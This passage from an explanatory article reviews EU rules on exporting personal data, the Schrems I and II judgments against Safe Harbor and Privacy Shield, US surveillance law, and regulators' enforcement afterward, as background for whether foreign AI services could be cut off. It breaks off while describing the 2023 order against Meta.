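# Transatlantic data transfer rulings as a precedent for cutting off foreign AI services

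## What rules govern personal data that leaves the EU?

The European Union restricts the export of personal data, which means any information about an identifiable person. A company or public body may send personal data to a country outside the EU only if it remains similarly protected there. Transfers to the United States have been difficult to reconcile with this rule for a quarter of a century, because most of the internet and cloud companies that Europeans use are American, and US intelligence agencies have wide powers to obtain foreigners' communications from them. In 2015 and again in 2020, the EU's highest court struck down the legal arrangement under which companies were sending personal data to the United States.

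Much of what people type into a chatbot is also personal data, and most of the leading AI models come from American or Chinese companies. Whether a court or regulator could cut off access to a foreign AI model, as the court removed the legal basis for those data flows, depends largely on what EU law lets each institution stop.

### The legal routes for sending data abroad

The rules on exporting personal data are in Chapter V of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. A transfer takes place when an organisation that falls under the GDPR sends personal data to a separate organisation outside the EU, or gives that organisation access to it. A file stored on a server in Frankfurt is therefore transferred if an engineer at a separate company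 in California can open it. It is less clear whether typing into a foreign chatbot counts as a transfer. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein also apply the GDPR and are treated like EU countries under these rules.

The simplest way to make a transfer lawful is an adequacy decision under Article 45. The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopts one if it finds that another country's law and practice protect personal data well enough. Data can then flow there without any further contract or permit. Besides the country's privacy statute, the Commission must consider the rule of law, public authorities' access to data, and the remedies open to individuals. The Court of Justice requires "essentially equivalent" protection, which need not copy the EU's but must be as good in substance. Brazil received an adequacy decision in January 2026, about four months after the Commission opened the procedure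 (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*).

An adequacy decision can cover only part of a country. The decision for the United States, the Data Privacy Framework of July 2023, covers only American companies that certify to the US Department of Commerce that they follow its principles. The Commission must review adequacy decisions regularly, and it can amend, suspend or repeal one if protection declines. When the European Commission (2025) renewed its decisions on the United Kingdom, it scheduled a review after four years. It published its first review of the Data Privacy Framework much sooner, on 9 October 2024 (European Commission, *Adequacy decisions*).

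Without an adequacy decision, the sender must provide safeguards under Article 46, and the people concerned must have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. The usual safeguard is a set of standard contractual clauses, which the Commission has approved in advance and which the sender and recipient sign. Multinational groups can instead ask regulators to approve binding internal rules.

In its second ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2020) reproduced the standard contractual clauses then in use. The foreign recipient promised to process the data only on the sender's instructions and warranted that it had no reason to believe its own country's law would prevent this. If that law changed for the worse, the recipient had to tell the sender, who could then suspend the transfer or end the contract. The recipient also had to report any binding law enforcement demand for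 the data, unless the law forbade it to do so. The people whose data was transferred could enforce many of these terms, although they had not signed the contract. In 2021 the Commission issued a longer set of clauses with the same general structure.

The weakness of contractual clauses is that they bind only the parties that sign them, which don't include foreign intelligence agencies. The old clauses addressed this in a footnote that let a recipient obey its own state's demands without breaking the contract, provided those demands went no further than necessary in a democratic society to protect interests such as national security. So a company that relies on clauses still has to ask how far the foreign state's powers reach, which is much the same question the Commission faces when it considers adequacy.

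Article 49 covers the remaining cases with a short list of exceptions. A company may transfer data if the person explicitly consents after being told of the risks, or if the transfer is necessary to perform a contract with that person, as when a travel agent sends a guest's name to a hotel in Chicago. Other exceptions cover legal claims and emergencies in which someone's life is at stake. European regulators read the list narrowly and do not accept it as a basis for large, routine transfers. Where no adequacy decision exists, Article 49 also allows EU or national law to expressly limit the export of specific categories of data for important reasons of public interest. A member state that does this must notify the Commission.

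### Who decides, and who can overrule whom

The Commission adopts adequacy decisions, but national data protection authorities enforce the GDPR against individual companies. Under Article 52, these authorities may not seek or take instructions from anyone, including their own governments and the Commission. Anyone who thinks a company has mishandled their data can complain to an authority, and can take the authority to court if it ignores the complaint or does not update them on it within three months.

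An authority has more freedom to stop transfers that rely on contractual clauses than those that rely on an adequacy decision. Under a 2010 Commission decision, it could suspend transfers that relied on the clauses only in three listed situations. After the 2015 ruling, the Commission deleted the list and acknowledged that its approval of the clauses did not prevent an authority from suspending or banning a transfer that broke data protection law. In *Judgment in Case C-311/18* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the clauses were valid but the adequacy decision for the United States was not. An adequacy decision binds every authority for as long as it stands, so a regulator that thinks the Commission misjudged a country has to bring the matter before a court instead of acting on its own.

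Only the EU courts can strike such a decision down. The institution called the Court of Justice of the European Union contains two courts, and cases reach them in different ways:

- The General Court hears direct actions. A person or company that a decision directly affects can ask it to annul the decision, but has only about two months to file. Whoever loses can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.
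- The Court of Justice, the higher of the two, also answers questions from national courts. Typically someone complains to an authority and the dispute ends up before a national judge. A judge who doubts that the adequacy decision is valid has to refer the question to Luxembourg, because no national court may set aside an EU act by itself.

Both annulments arose from questions from the Irish High Court, whereas the challenge to the Data Privacy Framework began in the General Court. Challenges through national courts are slow but generally have no deadline, so an adequacy decision can still be challenged after its first two months, for as long as it exists.

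Ireland features so often because the GDPR gives each company operating across the EU a lead regulator. Under Article 56, this is the authority of the country where the company has its main EU establishment, and it acts as the company's sole contact for cross-border matters. Meta, Google and Apple all run their European businesses from Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is their lead regulator for the whole Union. The 2020 case, whose full name is *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland and Maximillian Schrems*, started with a complaint by Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner.

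Other national authorities can challenge the lead authority's decision. Article 60 requires the lead authority to send a draft to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If it rejects a reasoned objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national regulators and can issue a binding decision. The company must then comply in all its EU establishments. This process takes time, but authorities can sometimes act without it. An authority can handle a matter that substantially affects people only in its own country if the lead authority leaves the case to it. In urgent cases, it can also impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months.

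All of this applies only to companies with an establishment in the EU. A foreign company without one has no lead authority, and any national regulator can act against it directly. That could matter for a new AI company, which may have millions of European users before it opens a European office.

### What a regulator can order

Article 58(2) of the GDPR gives every EU data protection authority the same corrective powers. The mildest are warnings and reprimands. An authority can also order a company to bring its processing into line with the GDPR by a set date, or to erase data. The strongest measures are a temporary or permanent ban on processing (point (f)), a fine (point (i)), and an order to suspend data flows to a recipient outside the EU (point (j)). For a breach of the transfer rules, the fine can reach €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.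 An authority can combine a fine with any other measure. The company can challenge all of these measures in court, and a judge may suspend an order until the appeal is over.

A suspension order differs from a service block, which makes a service unavailable to people in a territory, wherever their data goes. Suppose an authority orders a social network to stop sending European users' data to its American parent company. The network could keep the data on servers in Europe and shut its American staff out of them, or it could look for another lawful route for the transfer. If either works, its users may notice nothing. The network might also conclude that the service cannot work without the transfer and withdraw from Europe, but the order itself would not require that.

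Of the powers in Article 58(2), the ban on processing comes closest to blocking a service, since hardly any online service can run without handling its users' personal data. A company that obeys a complete ban has to switch the service off for the people the ban protects. Even then, the authority acts on the company and not on the network, since Article 58(2) doesn't mention internet providers or app stores. However, Article 58(6) lets member states add powers, so some national regulators may be able to go further than others.

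### The rights at stake and American surveillance law

The adequacy cases rest on three articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 7 protects private life and communications. Article 8 protects personal data and requires an independent authority to oversee its use. Article 47 gives anyone whose rights have been violated an effective remedy before an independent tribunal. The Charter has the same legal rank as the EU treaties and so outranks any Commission decision, which allows the courts to test an adequacy decision against it. A law may limit the rights in Articles 7 and 8 if the limits are clear and proportionate and leave the core of the right intact. In practice, the argument is about whether a foreign state's surveillance powers meet these conditions, and whether Europeans subject to them can seek a remedy before a tribunal.

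The argument centres on an American surveillance power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. The Act ordinarily requires the government to show a judge probable cause that a particular target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, a special court instead approves the government's procedures for up to a year at a time, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The government can then require communications providers to help it target non-Americans it reasonably believes are abroad. The PRISM programme collects communications from internet companies, and Upstream taps the cables that carry internet traffic.

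The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, estimates that there were 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. The government had 606 targets in 2025 under orders that required probable cause. The US government denies that Section 702 surveillance is bulk collection. Analysts have to justify in writing each phone number or email address they select, the Justice Department reviews the National Security Agency's choices, and the court can restrict the programme if the agencies break the rules. These rules constrain the agencies, but no judge approves individual targets, as the Commission acknowledged in the 2016 decision that the Court of Justice later struck down.

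Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued because court approvals remain valid until they expire. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, dates the latest approval to 17 March 2026, which allows surveillance into March 2027. Supporters in both parties want to revive the law by attaching it to the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), and the question was still open in mid-November. Much of the fight in Congress is over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected material for Americans' communications. Such a rule would do nothing for Europeans, as the anoni.net community points out in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

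Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981 to govern surveillance abroad, is older and looser than Section 702. It does not require probable cause or court approval, according to *Executive Order 12333* by the watchdog group POGO. It also does not let agencies compel companies to hand over data, so they use it to collect data themselves, for instance from cables outside the United States. The National Security Agency relied on it to intercept unencrypted traffic between Google's and Yahoo's data centres, according to the privacy group EPIC in *Executive Order 12333*. In its 2016 decision, the Commission admitted that the legal remedies it had listed for Europeans did not cover surveillance under this order. The end of Section 702 would not necessarily leave Europeans better protected. Six days before it lapsed, two senior Republican senators urged the administration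 to draft a new executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

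## Why did the EU's top court strike down Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield?

The court struck down the European Commission's approvals of both arrangements because US intelligence agencies could obtain Europeans' data without tight legal limits, and Europeans had no effective way to challenge this in court. Both cases grew out of a single complaint by Max Schrems, so lawyers call the judgments Schrems I and Schrems II.

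### The complaint about Facebook

People in the EU who join Facebook sign a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which sends some or all of their data to the American parent company's servers. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents about American surveillance that Edward Snowden, a former contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked. On 25 June, Schrems asked Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner to stop Facebook Ireland from sending his data to the United States. He argued that American law and practice did not protect the data from surveillance by agencies such as the NSA.

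The Commissioner refused to investigate because Schrems had no evidence that the NSA had looked at his own data, and because the European Commission had already found American protection adequate when it approved Safe Harbor in 2000. Under Safe Harbor, an American company could receive European data once it had certified to the US Department of Commerce that it followed a set of privacy principles. By September 2013, 3,246 companies had done so.

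Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court. The judge accepted that the surveillance served legitimate aims, but found that Snowden had revealed a "significant over-reach" by the agencies. He also found that under Irish law alone, the Commissioner should have investigated. Because the Commission's finding was an act of EU law, the High Court referred the case to the EU's top court in July 2014. It asked only whether that finding stopped a regulator from investigating such a complaint. Schrems had not formally challenged Safe Harbor itself.

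### The regulator's duty to examine complaints

On 6 October 2015, in *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner*, the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with the Irish regulator that a national regulator could not rule US data protection inadequate while the Commission's adequacy decision stood (paragraph 52). But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles people to bring a claim to an independent authority, and the Commission cannot take that right away by adopting a decision (paragraphs 53 to 58). The authority must therefore examine the complaint "with all due diligence" (paragraph 63).

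The Court also required that complainants be able to go to a national court if the authority rejects their complaint, and that the authority be able to do so if it agrees with them (paragraphs 64 and 65). From there, either case can reach the Court in Luxembourg. One user's complaint can therefore lead the Court to strike down an arrangement that thousands of companies rely on, and the regulator cannot prevent this by refusing to examine the complaint.

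### The test and how Safe Harbor failed it

The Court could have stopped there, since it had answered the question. It went on to consider whether Safe Harbor was valid, because both Schrems and the High Court seemed to doubt it (paragraph 67). The judges did not number their steps, but in 2015 and again in 2020 their reasoning came down to four questions:

1. Can the foreign state get access to the data? If its authorities can obtain or keep transferred data, this already interferes with the right to private life (paragraph 87 in 2015, paragraph 171 in 2020).
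2. Does the law limit that access to what is strictly necessary? It must contain clear and precise rules about the scope of the power, and minimum safeguards against abuse (paragraphs 91 to 93 in 2015, paragraphs 175 and 176 in 2020).
3. Does the individual have a remedy? People must be able to go before an independent and impartial court to see the data held about them, or to have it corrected or erased (paragraph 95 in 2015, paragraph 194 in 2020).
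4. Is the resulting protection essentially equivalent to the EU's? The foreign country may use different means, but they have to work in practice, and the Commission must give reasons for finding that they do (paragraphs 73, 74 and 96 in 2015, paragraph 162 in 2020).

The Court also said it would review the Commission's answers strictly, because so many people's rights were at stake (paragraph 78). It would take account of events after the Commission's decision (paragraph 77), so it could consider surveillance that came to light 13 years after the Commission approved Safe Harbor.

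Safe Harbor did not prevent US authorities from accessing transferred data. Its principles bound only the companies that signed up to them, not American public authorities (paragraph 82). Where the principles conflicted with US national security or law enforcement requirements, the companies had to disregard the principles (paragraph 86). The Commission had not found that any American rules limited what the agencies could do with the data (paragraph 88), nor had it identified a remedy for people whose data the agencies accessed. The US Federal Trade Commission and private dispute bodies could deal with a company that broke the principles, but not with a complaint about government surveillance (paragraph 89).

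The Commission's own reports weakened its position. In November 2013 it wrote that American authorities could process the transferred data beyond what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no means of seeing, correcting or erasing it. All the companies in the PRISM surveillance programme appeared to be members of Safe Harbor. The Commission concluded that Safe Harbor could not continue as it was, but kept it in place while negotiating with Washington, partly because revoking it would hurt the member companies.

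On equivalence, the Court held Safe Harbor invalid because the Commission had never stated that the United States in fact ensured adequate protection through its laws or international commitments. It saw no need to examine the content of the Safe Harbor principles (paragraphs 97 and 98). The Court did not formally rule that American law was inadequate, but it came close. It said that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life (paragraph 94), and the High Court had described American surveillance in much those terms.

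The Commission was therefore free to try again with a better-reasoned decision. Privacy Shield, which it adopted on 12 July 2016, contained written assurances from senior US officials and a long assessment of American surveillance law.

### How Privacy Shield came before the Court

After the first ruling, the High Court sent Schrems's complaint back to the Irish regulator. Facebook then explained that it transferred much of its data under standard contractual clauses, so the end of Safe Harbor had not resolved the complaint. Schrems rewrote it in December 2015 and asked the regulator to stop those transfers too.

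In May 2016 a new Commissioner provisionally agreed that American law gave Europeans too little protection, and thought contractual clauses could not fix this. A week later she followed the route the Court had described in 2015 by asking the High Court to refer the question to Luxembourg. The High Court heard evidence on American law, with the US government taking part, and sent Luxembourg eleven questions in May 2018.

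Privacy Shield did not exist when the Commissioner went to court, and her action concerned only the contractual clauses. Facebook brought Privacy Shield into the dispute by arguing that the Commission's finding in it bound the regulator even when data moved under those clauses. The High Court also asked whether the complaints official introduced by Privacy Shield was an effective remedy. The judges in Luxembourg concluded that these points raised the question of whether Privacy Shield was valid (paragraphs 160 and 161 of the 2020 judgment). As in 2015, they annulled an arrangement that the original action had not formally challenged.

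The Court of Justice of the European Union first had to decide whether EU law applied to a dispute about what a foreign state did for its own security. In *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020), it held that the GDPR applied because one company was sending data from a member state to another company for commercial purposes. This was so even if a foreign agency might later process the data (paragraphs 83 to 89). The EU treaty reserves national security to the member states, but that clause protects only EU countries (paragraph 81). The Court's Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before the judges rule, had similarly thought that possible processing by foreign security agencies did not remove the transfer from EU law, because such processing was not the purpose of the transfer (EU Law Analysis, 2019).

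The High Court had also asked whether to assess American law against EU law (including the Charter), the European Convention on Human Rights or the member states' own laws. The Court of Justice chose the GDPR, read in the light of the Charter (paragraph 101).

### Why American law failed in 2020

Privacy Shield, like Safe Harbor, let US national security requirements override the privacy principles, so the Court again found that the US government had access to transferred data (paragraphs 164 and 165). This time the Commission had examined the limits on that access, and the judges could test its findings.

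The court began with Section 702, under which, as the Commission had acknowledged, no judge approves individual surveillance targets (paragraph 179). It found that the law itself set no limits on the surveillance power and gave no guarantees to the foreigners it might affect (paragraph 180).

The Commission had relied on PPD-28, a 2014 presidential directive that told US intelligence agencies to keep their collection "as tailored as feasible". The US government acknowledged to the Court that the directive gave people no rights they could enforce against the authorities in court (paragraph 181). PPD-28 also allowed bulk collection where the agencies could not focus on a particular target. Together with Executive Order 12333, it let them collect data in bulk on its way to the United States, without judicial review or sufficiently clear limits (paragraph 183).

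The Court concluded that neither surveillance power was limited to what was strictly necessary (paragraph 184). It based this conclusion and its finding on remedies partly on Executive Order 12333, although Nash (2025) writes in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* that the Court mentioned the order only in passing.

The proportionality test requires the law that grants a power to define its scope as well. An agency's careful targeting and internal review do not make up for the absence of limits that a court can enforce. The American argument that Section 702 surveillance is targeted therefore did not answer the main objection.

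The Commission had admitted a gap in legal remedies for surveillance under Executive Order 12333, but it believed that a new official, the Privacy Shield ombudsperson, made up for it. Europeans could ask this senior State Department official to look into possible surveillance of their data. The Court found that the ombudsperson was not independent enough, since the ombudsperson was appointed by the Secretary of State, reported to the Secretary, and had no protection against dismissal (paragraph 195). The ombudsperson also had no evident power to give the intelligence agencies binding orders. The US government had promised that the agencies would correct any violation, but individuals could not legally enforce that promise (paragraph 196).

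The Court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 because the Commission had not made the necessary findings. The Commission did make them for Privacy Shield, but in 2020 the Court held that they were wrong and that Privacy Shield was therefore invalid as a whole (paragraphs 198 to 201 of the 2020 judgment).

### Why the contractual clauses survived

The High Court's doubt about standard contractual clauses was reasonable, since the clauses do not bind the NSA. The Court answered that when the Commission approves clauses, it makes no finding about any particular country. It approves a contract that companies can use anywhere, and it does not have to assess the law of every destination first (paragraph 130). The clauses' validity depends on whether they contain workable means of stopping a transfer when the recipient cannot honour them (paragraph 137), and the Court found that they did.

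In return, the judges spelled out what the exporter has to do:

- Before any transfer, the exporter must check with the recipient whether the law of the destination country allows the recipient to comply with the clauses (paragraph 142).
- If the clauses alone do not protect the data well enough, the exporter must add further safeguards (paragraphs 133 and 134). The Court did not say what these might be.
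- If no safeguard is sufficient, the exporter must suspend or end the transfer (paragraph 135). When the recipient reports that its national law prevents it from complying, it must also return or destroy the data it already has (paragraph 143).

The Court held that if an exporter does not stop a transfer itself, the data protection authority must suspend or ban it when the authority finds that the clauses cannot be honoured and that nothing else can protect the data (paragraphs 113 and 121). The only exception is where a valid adequacy decision covers the country. The Commissioner had thought such orders were for exceptional cases, and the High Court had asked whether an authority could choose not to act. If national authorities reach different conclusions about the same country, one of them can refer the matter to the European Data Protection Board (paragraph 147).

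The standard contractual clauses remained valid, but it was far from clear that companies could still use them to send data to the United States. Transfers under the clauses need the same essentially equivalent protection as transfers under an adequacy decision (paragraph 105), and the Court had just found that Section 702 did not meet that standard. A cloud provider that can read its customers' data and falls under Section 702 cannot solve that problem by signing a contract. The ruling also left individual exporters, many of them small, to assess foreign surveillance law, a task at which the Commission had failed twice.

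### What matters for a comparison with other services

The Court did not rule on Facebook's conduct in either case. The Commission had reported in 2013 that a significant number of Safe Harbor companies broke the rules, but the Court did not need this to reach its result. The 2020 ruling depended on American law rather than on any misuse of data by Facebook, so no company could have saved Privacy Shield by protecting its customers' data better. Only the US government could change the law or create a proper remedy. The annulment affected every participating company, whether or not an intelligence agency had ever asked it for anything.

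Schrems never had to prove that surveillance had harmed him. The regulator rejected his complaint partly because he could not show that the NSA had seen his data, but the Court held that the state's access interferes with people's rights even if the information is not sensitive and nobody has suffered any consequences. Anyone whose data has been or could be sent abroad can complain (paragraph 53). American courts are much stricter. They reject claims from people who cannot show "standing", a sufficient personal stake in the case, which is hard when the surveillance is secret. The Irish High Court listed this among the obstacles Europeans faced in the United States.

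The judgments also took effect at once. The 2015 ruling contained no transition period. In 2020 the Court considered keeping Privacy Shield in force temporarily to avoid a legal vacuum, as it can when it annuls an EU act. It decided there would be no vacuum, because companies could still use the exceptions in Article 49 of the GDPR (paragraph 202 of the judgment). This reasoning is rather weak, because those exceptions are narrow. A company that had relied on Privacy Shield alone lost its legal basis on the day of the judgment. But the Court did not order Facebook or anyone else to stop sending data, which was a matter for the companies and the regulators.

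### Is there a double standard?

The most common criticism of the 2020 ruling is that the Court holds the United States to a standard that European governments do not have to meet. Kerry (2021), in *The oracle at Luxembourg*, points out that the Charter and the EU treaty both limit the Union's authority over its members' national security, yet the Court used the Charter to judge American surveillance. The European Law Blog's *Schrems II and Surveillance* calls it remarkable that EU law cannot reach surveillance by European intelligence services but can reach surveillance by a foreign state. The Law Society of Ireland's *Schrems ruling* accuses the Court of hypocrisy, citing the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights for the claim that only a small fraction of member states give their citizens the protection the Court demands of the United States.

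The Court had good legal grounds for its decision, though they don't show that the result is fair. It was ruling on a European company's export of data, which falls within its jurisdiction, and it had no power over the NSA. The EU's legislators had also expressly told the Commission to consider a foreign country's national security laws when assessing whether that country protects data adequately (paragraph 87 of the 2020 judgment). If those laws did not count, a company could escape the EU's protection by moving the data abroad.

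The Court gave a better reply to the charge of unfairness less than three months later, on 6 October 2020, when it ruled on surveillance by member states in cases brought by the campaign groups Privacy International and La Quadrature du Net. Nine governments argued that national security was outside the Court's authority. *How Europe's Intelligence Services Aim to Avoid the EU's Highest Court* (Christakis and Propp, 2021) explains that, under the rulings, EU law applies when a state orders telecoms companies to keep or hand over data, with the same requirement that the measure be strictly necessary, but not when an intelligence agency collects the data itself. The judges allowed governments to order the general retention of communications data in response to a serious threat to national security, but only for a limited time.

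This largely answers the objection for Section 702, since that law also works by compelling companies to hand over data. It does not answer it for Executive Order 12333, under which American agencies collect data themselves. A European agency that did the same would fall outside EU law, but the Court counted such collection against the United States. According to *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, the scope of EU law in this field also remains "unclear and convoluted" at a time when member states are buying spyware such as Pegasus, which gives its operator complete access to a target's phone.

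Another reply is that European agencies answer to a different court. All EU countries have signed the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has ruled on surveillance many times. The Advocate General in the 2020 case thought that where EU law does not reach the member states, foreign countries should also be judged by the Convention. The US government also urged the judges to apply the more lenient Strasbourg standards, but they declined.

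Christakis and Propp doubt that the Convention makes up the difference. When they wrote in March 2021, the Strasbourg court had never ruled on interception outside a member state's territory. Challenges to a 2015 French surveillance law were still pending, and the agencies could continue their surveillance in the meantime. The Strasbourg court also gives governments more discretion over national security than the EU's court in Luxembourg does. Two months later, in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, it found that Britain's bulk interception lacked adequate safeguards but accepted bulk interception in principle.

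The member states, too, seem to have found the Luxembourg standard hard to accept. France asked its highest administrative court to disregard the October 2020 ruling. In February 2021 the member states' governments backed a French amendment to a planned EU law on electronic communications. The amendment would have exempted all national security activities, including those private companies carried out on a government's orders. It never took effect, because the Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the planned law.

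EU law has no comparable national security exemption for foreign states such as the United States. As a result, Christakis and Propp note, a European data protection authority has no basis in EU law for penalising a company that gives data to a member state's intelligence service on national security grounds, but it can heavily fine a company for sending data to the United States, where the NSA might obtain it.

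## What happened to the data after each ruling?

Most of the data kept flowing to the United States. No ruling or order about data transfers has made a major consumer service unavailable in the EU. Regulators found many transfers unlawful, and their fines grew from €8,000 in 2016 to €1.2 billion in 2023. But the two orders that would have stopped a major platform's transfers never took effect. A new adequacy decision made the order against Meta moot, and an Irish court set aside the order against TikTok.

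### After Safe Harbor: October 2015 to August 2016

The Court allowed no transition period in 2015, so the national regulators created one. On 16 October, ten days after the ruling, their coordinating body at the time, the Article 29 Working Party (2015), announced that any transfer still relying on Safe Harbor was unlawful. Companies could still use standard contractual clauses and binding corporate rules for the time being. The regulators promised to take "all necessary and appropriate actions", possibly including coordinated ones, if EU and US authorities found no solution by the end of January 2016.

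Companies treated this as a grace period, although the regulators had kept the right to act on individual complaints. The regulators wrote in the same statement that the existing transfer tools were not the solution to mass surveillance, so they were tolerating contracts that they doubted could protect anyone from the NSA.

January 2016 ended without coordinated enforcement. On 2 February the Commission and the US government announced that they had agreed on Privacy Shield. The regulators replied the next day that they would not accept it blindly and asked to see all the documents by the end of February, according to Foley Hoag's *February 3, 2016 Statement of the Article 29 Working Party*. They continued to accept contractual clauses in the meantime.

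France's regulator, the CNIL, did act against Facebook that month, giving it three months to correct a list of breaches, including transfers that Safe Harbor no longer justified, as CMS's *Official warning from the CNIL* explains. The transfers continued, and when the CNIL fined Facebook €150,000 in 2017, it was for targeted advertising and tracking cookies.

Hamburg offers better evidence of what companies did. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information inspected 35 international companies based in the city and found that the vast majority had switched to standard contractual clauses within a few months (*Inadmissible data transfer to the USA*, 2016). A few had put nothing in place after six months, and by June the regulator had fined three of them. Adobe paid €8,000, the drinks brand Punica €9,000 and Unilever €11,000 (Fortune, 2016). The maximum fine was €300,000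 (*Hamburg Data Protection Watchdog Fines International Companies For Illegal Data Transfers*, 2016). All three companies had switched to the clauses during the proceedings, which helps to explain why their fines were so low. The inspected companies could afford lawyers, so smaller firms may well have done worse.

Privacy Shield took longer than planned because regulators and others were still worried about access by American agencies. According to Orrick's *EU-U.S. Privacy Shield launched by European Commission* (2016), the Commission obtained further US commitments on bulk collection and the ombudsperson, and it adopted the decision on 12 July 2016. Agence Europe's *Privacy shield becomes fully operational* notes that Austria, Romania, Bulgaria and Slovenia did not support it. The European Commission (2016) announced that American companies could certify from 1 August. The United States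 had been without an adequacy decision for just over nine months, and the data had moved under contracts instead.

### After Privacy Shield: the switch to contracts

By July 2020 more than 5,300 companies had joined Privacy Shield. This time the regulators refused to give companies a grace period. A week after the ruling, the European Data Protection Board, which had replaced the Working Party in 2018, said in its published answers to common questions that companies had to comply at once.

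Many companies already had a fallback. In a 2019 survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the consultancy EY, 88% of the organisations that sent data out of the EU used standard contractual clauses and 60% used Privacy Shield, so many used both. The ruling left the clauses valid, but companies that relied on them, as Facebook did, had to check whether they protected the data in practice.

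The Board explained how to do this in draft guidance of November 2020. An exporter has to list its transfers and the legal basis for each, then examine the law and practice of the destination country. It must add safeguards if the clauses alone are not enough, and repeat the assessment from time to time.

The guidance gives examples of technical safeguards. Encryption works if the data is merely stored abroad and only the exporter, or someone it trusts in Europe, holds the keys. Pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, works if the list linking codes to names stays in Europe and the foreign authorities could not identify people in some other way. But the Board could think of no effective technical safeguard for two very common situations, one where a cloud provider needs to read the data to do its job, and another where a company abroad opens the files remotely for its own business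 purposes, as when a parent company manages the staff of its European subsidiary.

Taken literally, this ruled out much of the ordinary use of American cloud services. The final version, of June 2021, was somewhat softer. It let exporters also consider whether the foreign authorities applied the problematic law in practice to their kind of data and recipient, provided they could document the answer. The Commission's new standard clauses, published the same month, took a similar approach. They also gave companies until 27 December 2022 to replace their old contracts, almost two and a half years after the ruling.

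At first, few companies seem to have had good answers about where their data went. In September 2020 noyb, the campaign group Schrems founded, published the replies its members received after asking 33 companies, including Airbnb, Netflix and WhatsApp, about their transfers. Some companies explained themselves in detail, some did not answer, and others appeared not to know where the data went. The sample was small and noyb chose it, so it cannot show how common such failures were, but these companies had the means to find out.

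Regulators rarely used their power to stop transfers quickly, but in April 2021 Portugal's gave the national statistics institute 12 hours to stop sending census data to the United States. The institute had been using Cloudflare, an American company that speeds up and protects websites. It stopped using Cloudflare and continued the census.

### The 101 complaints and Google Analytics

On 17 August 2020, a month after the ruling, noyb filed 101 complaints against websites in all 30 countries that apply the GDPR. Each website used either Google Analytics or a Facebook login tool. Google Analytics is code that website owners install to measure their audience. When someone opens a page, it sends Google their IP address, details of their browser and an identifying number stored in a cookie. Because the website owner installs the code, the owner legally counts as the exporter of this data, even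 if it never considered sending data to America.

Regulators across Europe received the complaints, all on the same question, so no one country could easily ignore it. The European Data Protection Board set up a task force to keep their answers from diverging too much.

Austria's regulator decided first, in December 2021, in a case about a website with health information. Google had argued that it protected the data with encryption, reviewed every government request and published statistics about the requests. The regulator found that these measures would not keep out American intelligence agencies, since Google held the encryption keys and would have to hand them over with the data. It also found that a cookie number combined with other details was personal data. It imposed no fine, and it rejected the complaint against Google itself because the transfer rules bind the exporter and not the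 recipient.

France's CNIL reached the same conclusion in February 2022 and gave an unnamed website one month to comply, if necessary by no longer using Google Analytics under the existing conditions. In June, Italy's regulator reprimanded the publisher Caffeina Media and gave it 90 days to comply. It rejected the common defence that Google shortened the IP addresses, because Google could combine a shortened address with other information it had about the same person.

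These decisions inconvenienced website owners but hardly affected the public, since visitors saw the same pages as before. Owners could switch from Google Analytics to a European competitor, or route the data through their own server to remove identifying details first, which the CNIL accepted if done properly. Google Analytics remained available throughout, and many European websites kept using it.

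The first fines came only in mid-2023, when Sweden's regulator fined the telecoms company Tele2 12 million kronor, about €1 million, and an online retailer a much smaller sum. A week later the Commission adopted the Data Privacy Framework. Google joined the framework, so European websites again had a lawful way to send Google the data.

### The order against Meta

Schrems's own complaint took much longer. In August 2020 Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a new inquiry into Facebook's transfers and told the company it was inclined to stop them. Facebook went to the Irish High Court, which halted the inquiry until 20 May 2021 and then let it continue.

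Facebook first warned about leaving Europe in court papers from September 2020, in which its head of data protection in Ireland swore that it was not clear how the company could keep offering Facebook and Instagram in the EU if it had to suspend the transfers. The company, by then renamed Meta, went further in its annual report of February 2022. It said that without a new transfer framework or some other legal basis, it would probably be unable to offer several of its most important products in Europe, including Facebook and Instagram. Bruno Le Maire, then France's finance minister, replied that life would be very good without Facebook. Within days the company published a post titled "Meta Is Absolutely Not Threatening to Leave Europe".

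It is hard to know how seriously to take these warnings. American securities law requires companies to disclose risks, and their lawyers tend to describe the worst case. Meta also had an interest in making Brussels and Washington hurry. But the technical problem was probably real. A user in Chicago might comment on a friend's post from Vienna, and Meta had built its systems to store and process both together. Separating out the European data would have been expensive, and some of it would still have had to cross the Atlantic.

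The Irish Data Protection Commission (2023) reports that in July 2022 it sent the other European regulators a draft decision finding the transfers unlawful and ordering Meta to suspend them. Meta had adopted the European Commission's new clauses and added its own safeguards, but the Irish regulator found that these did not address the risks the Court had identified. All the other authorities agreed with that finding and with the suspension. Four of the 47 also wanted a fine, and two of those wanted Meta to deal with the data it had already sent. The Irish regulator thought either measure would be disproportionate and referred the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, which overruled it on 13 April 2023.

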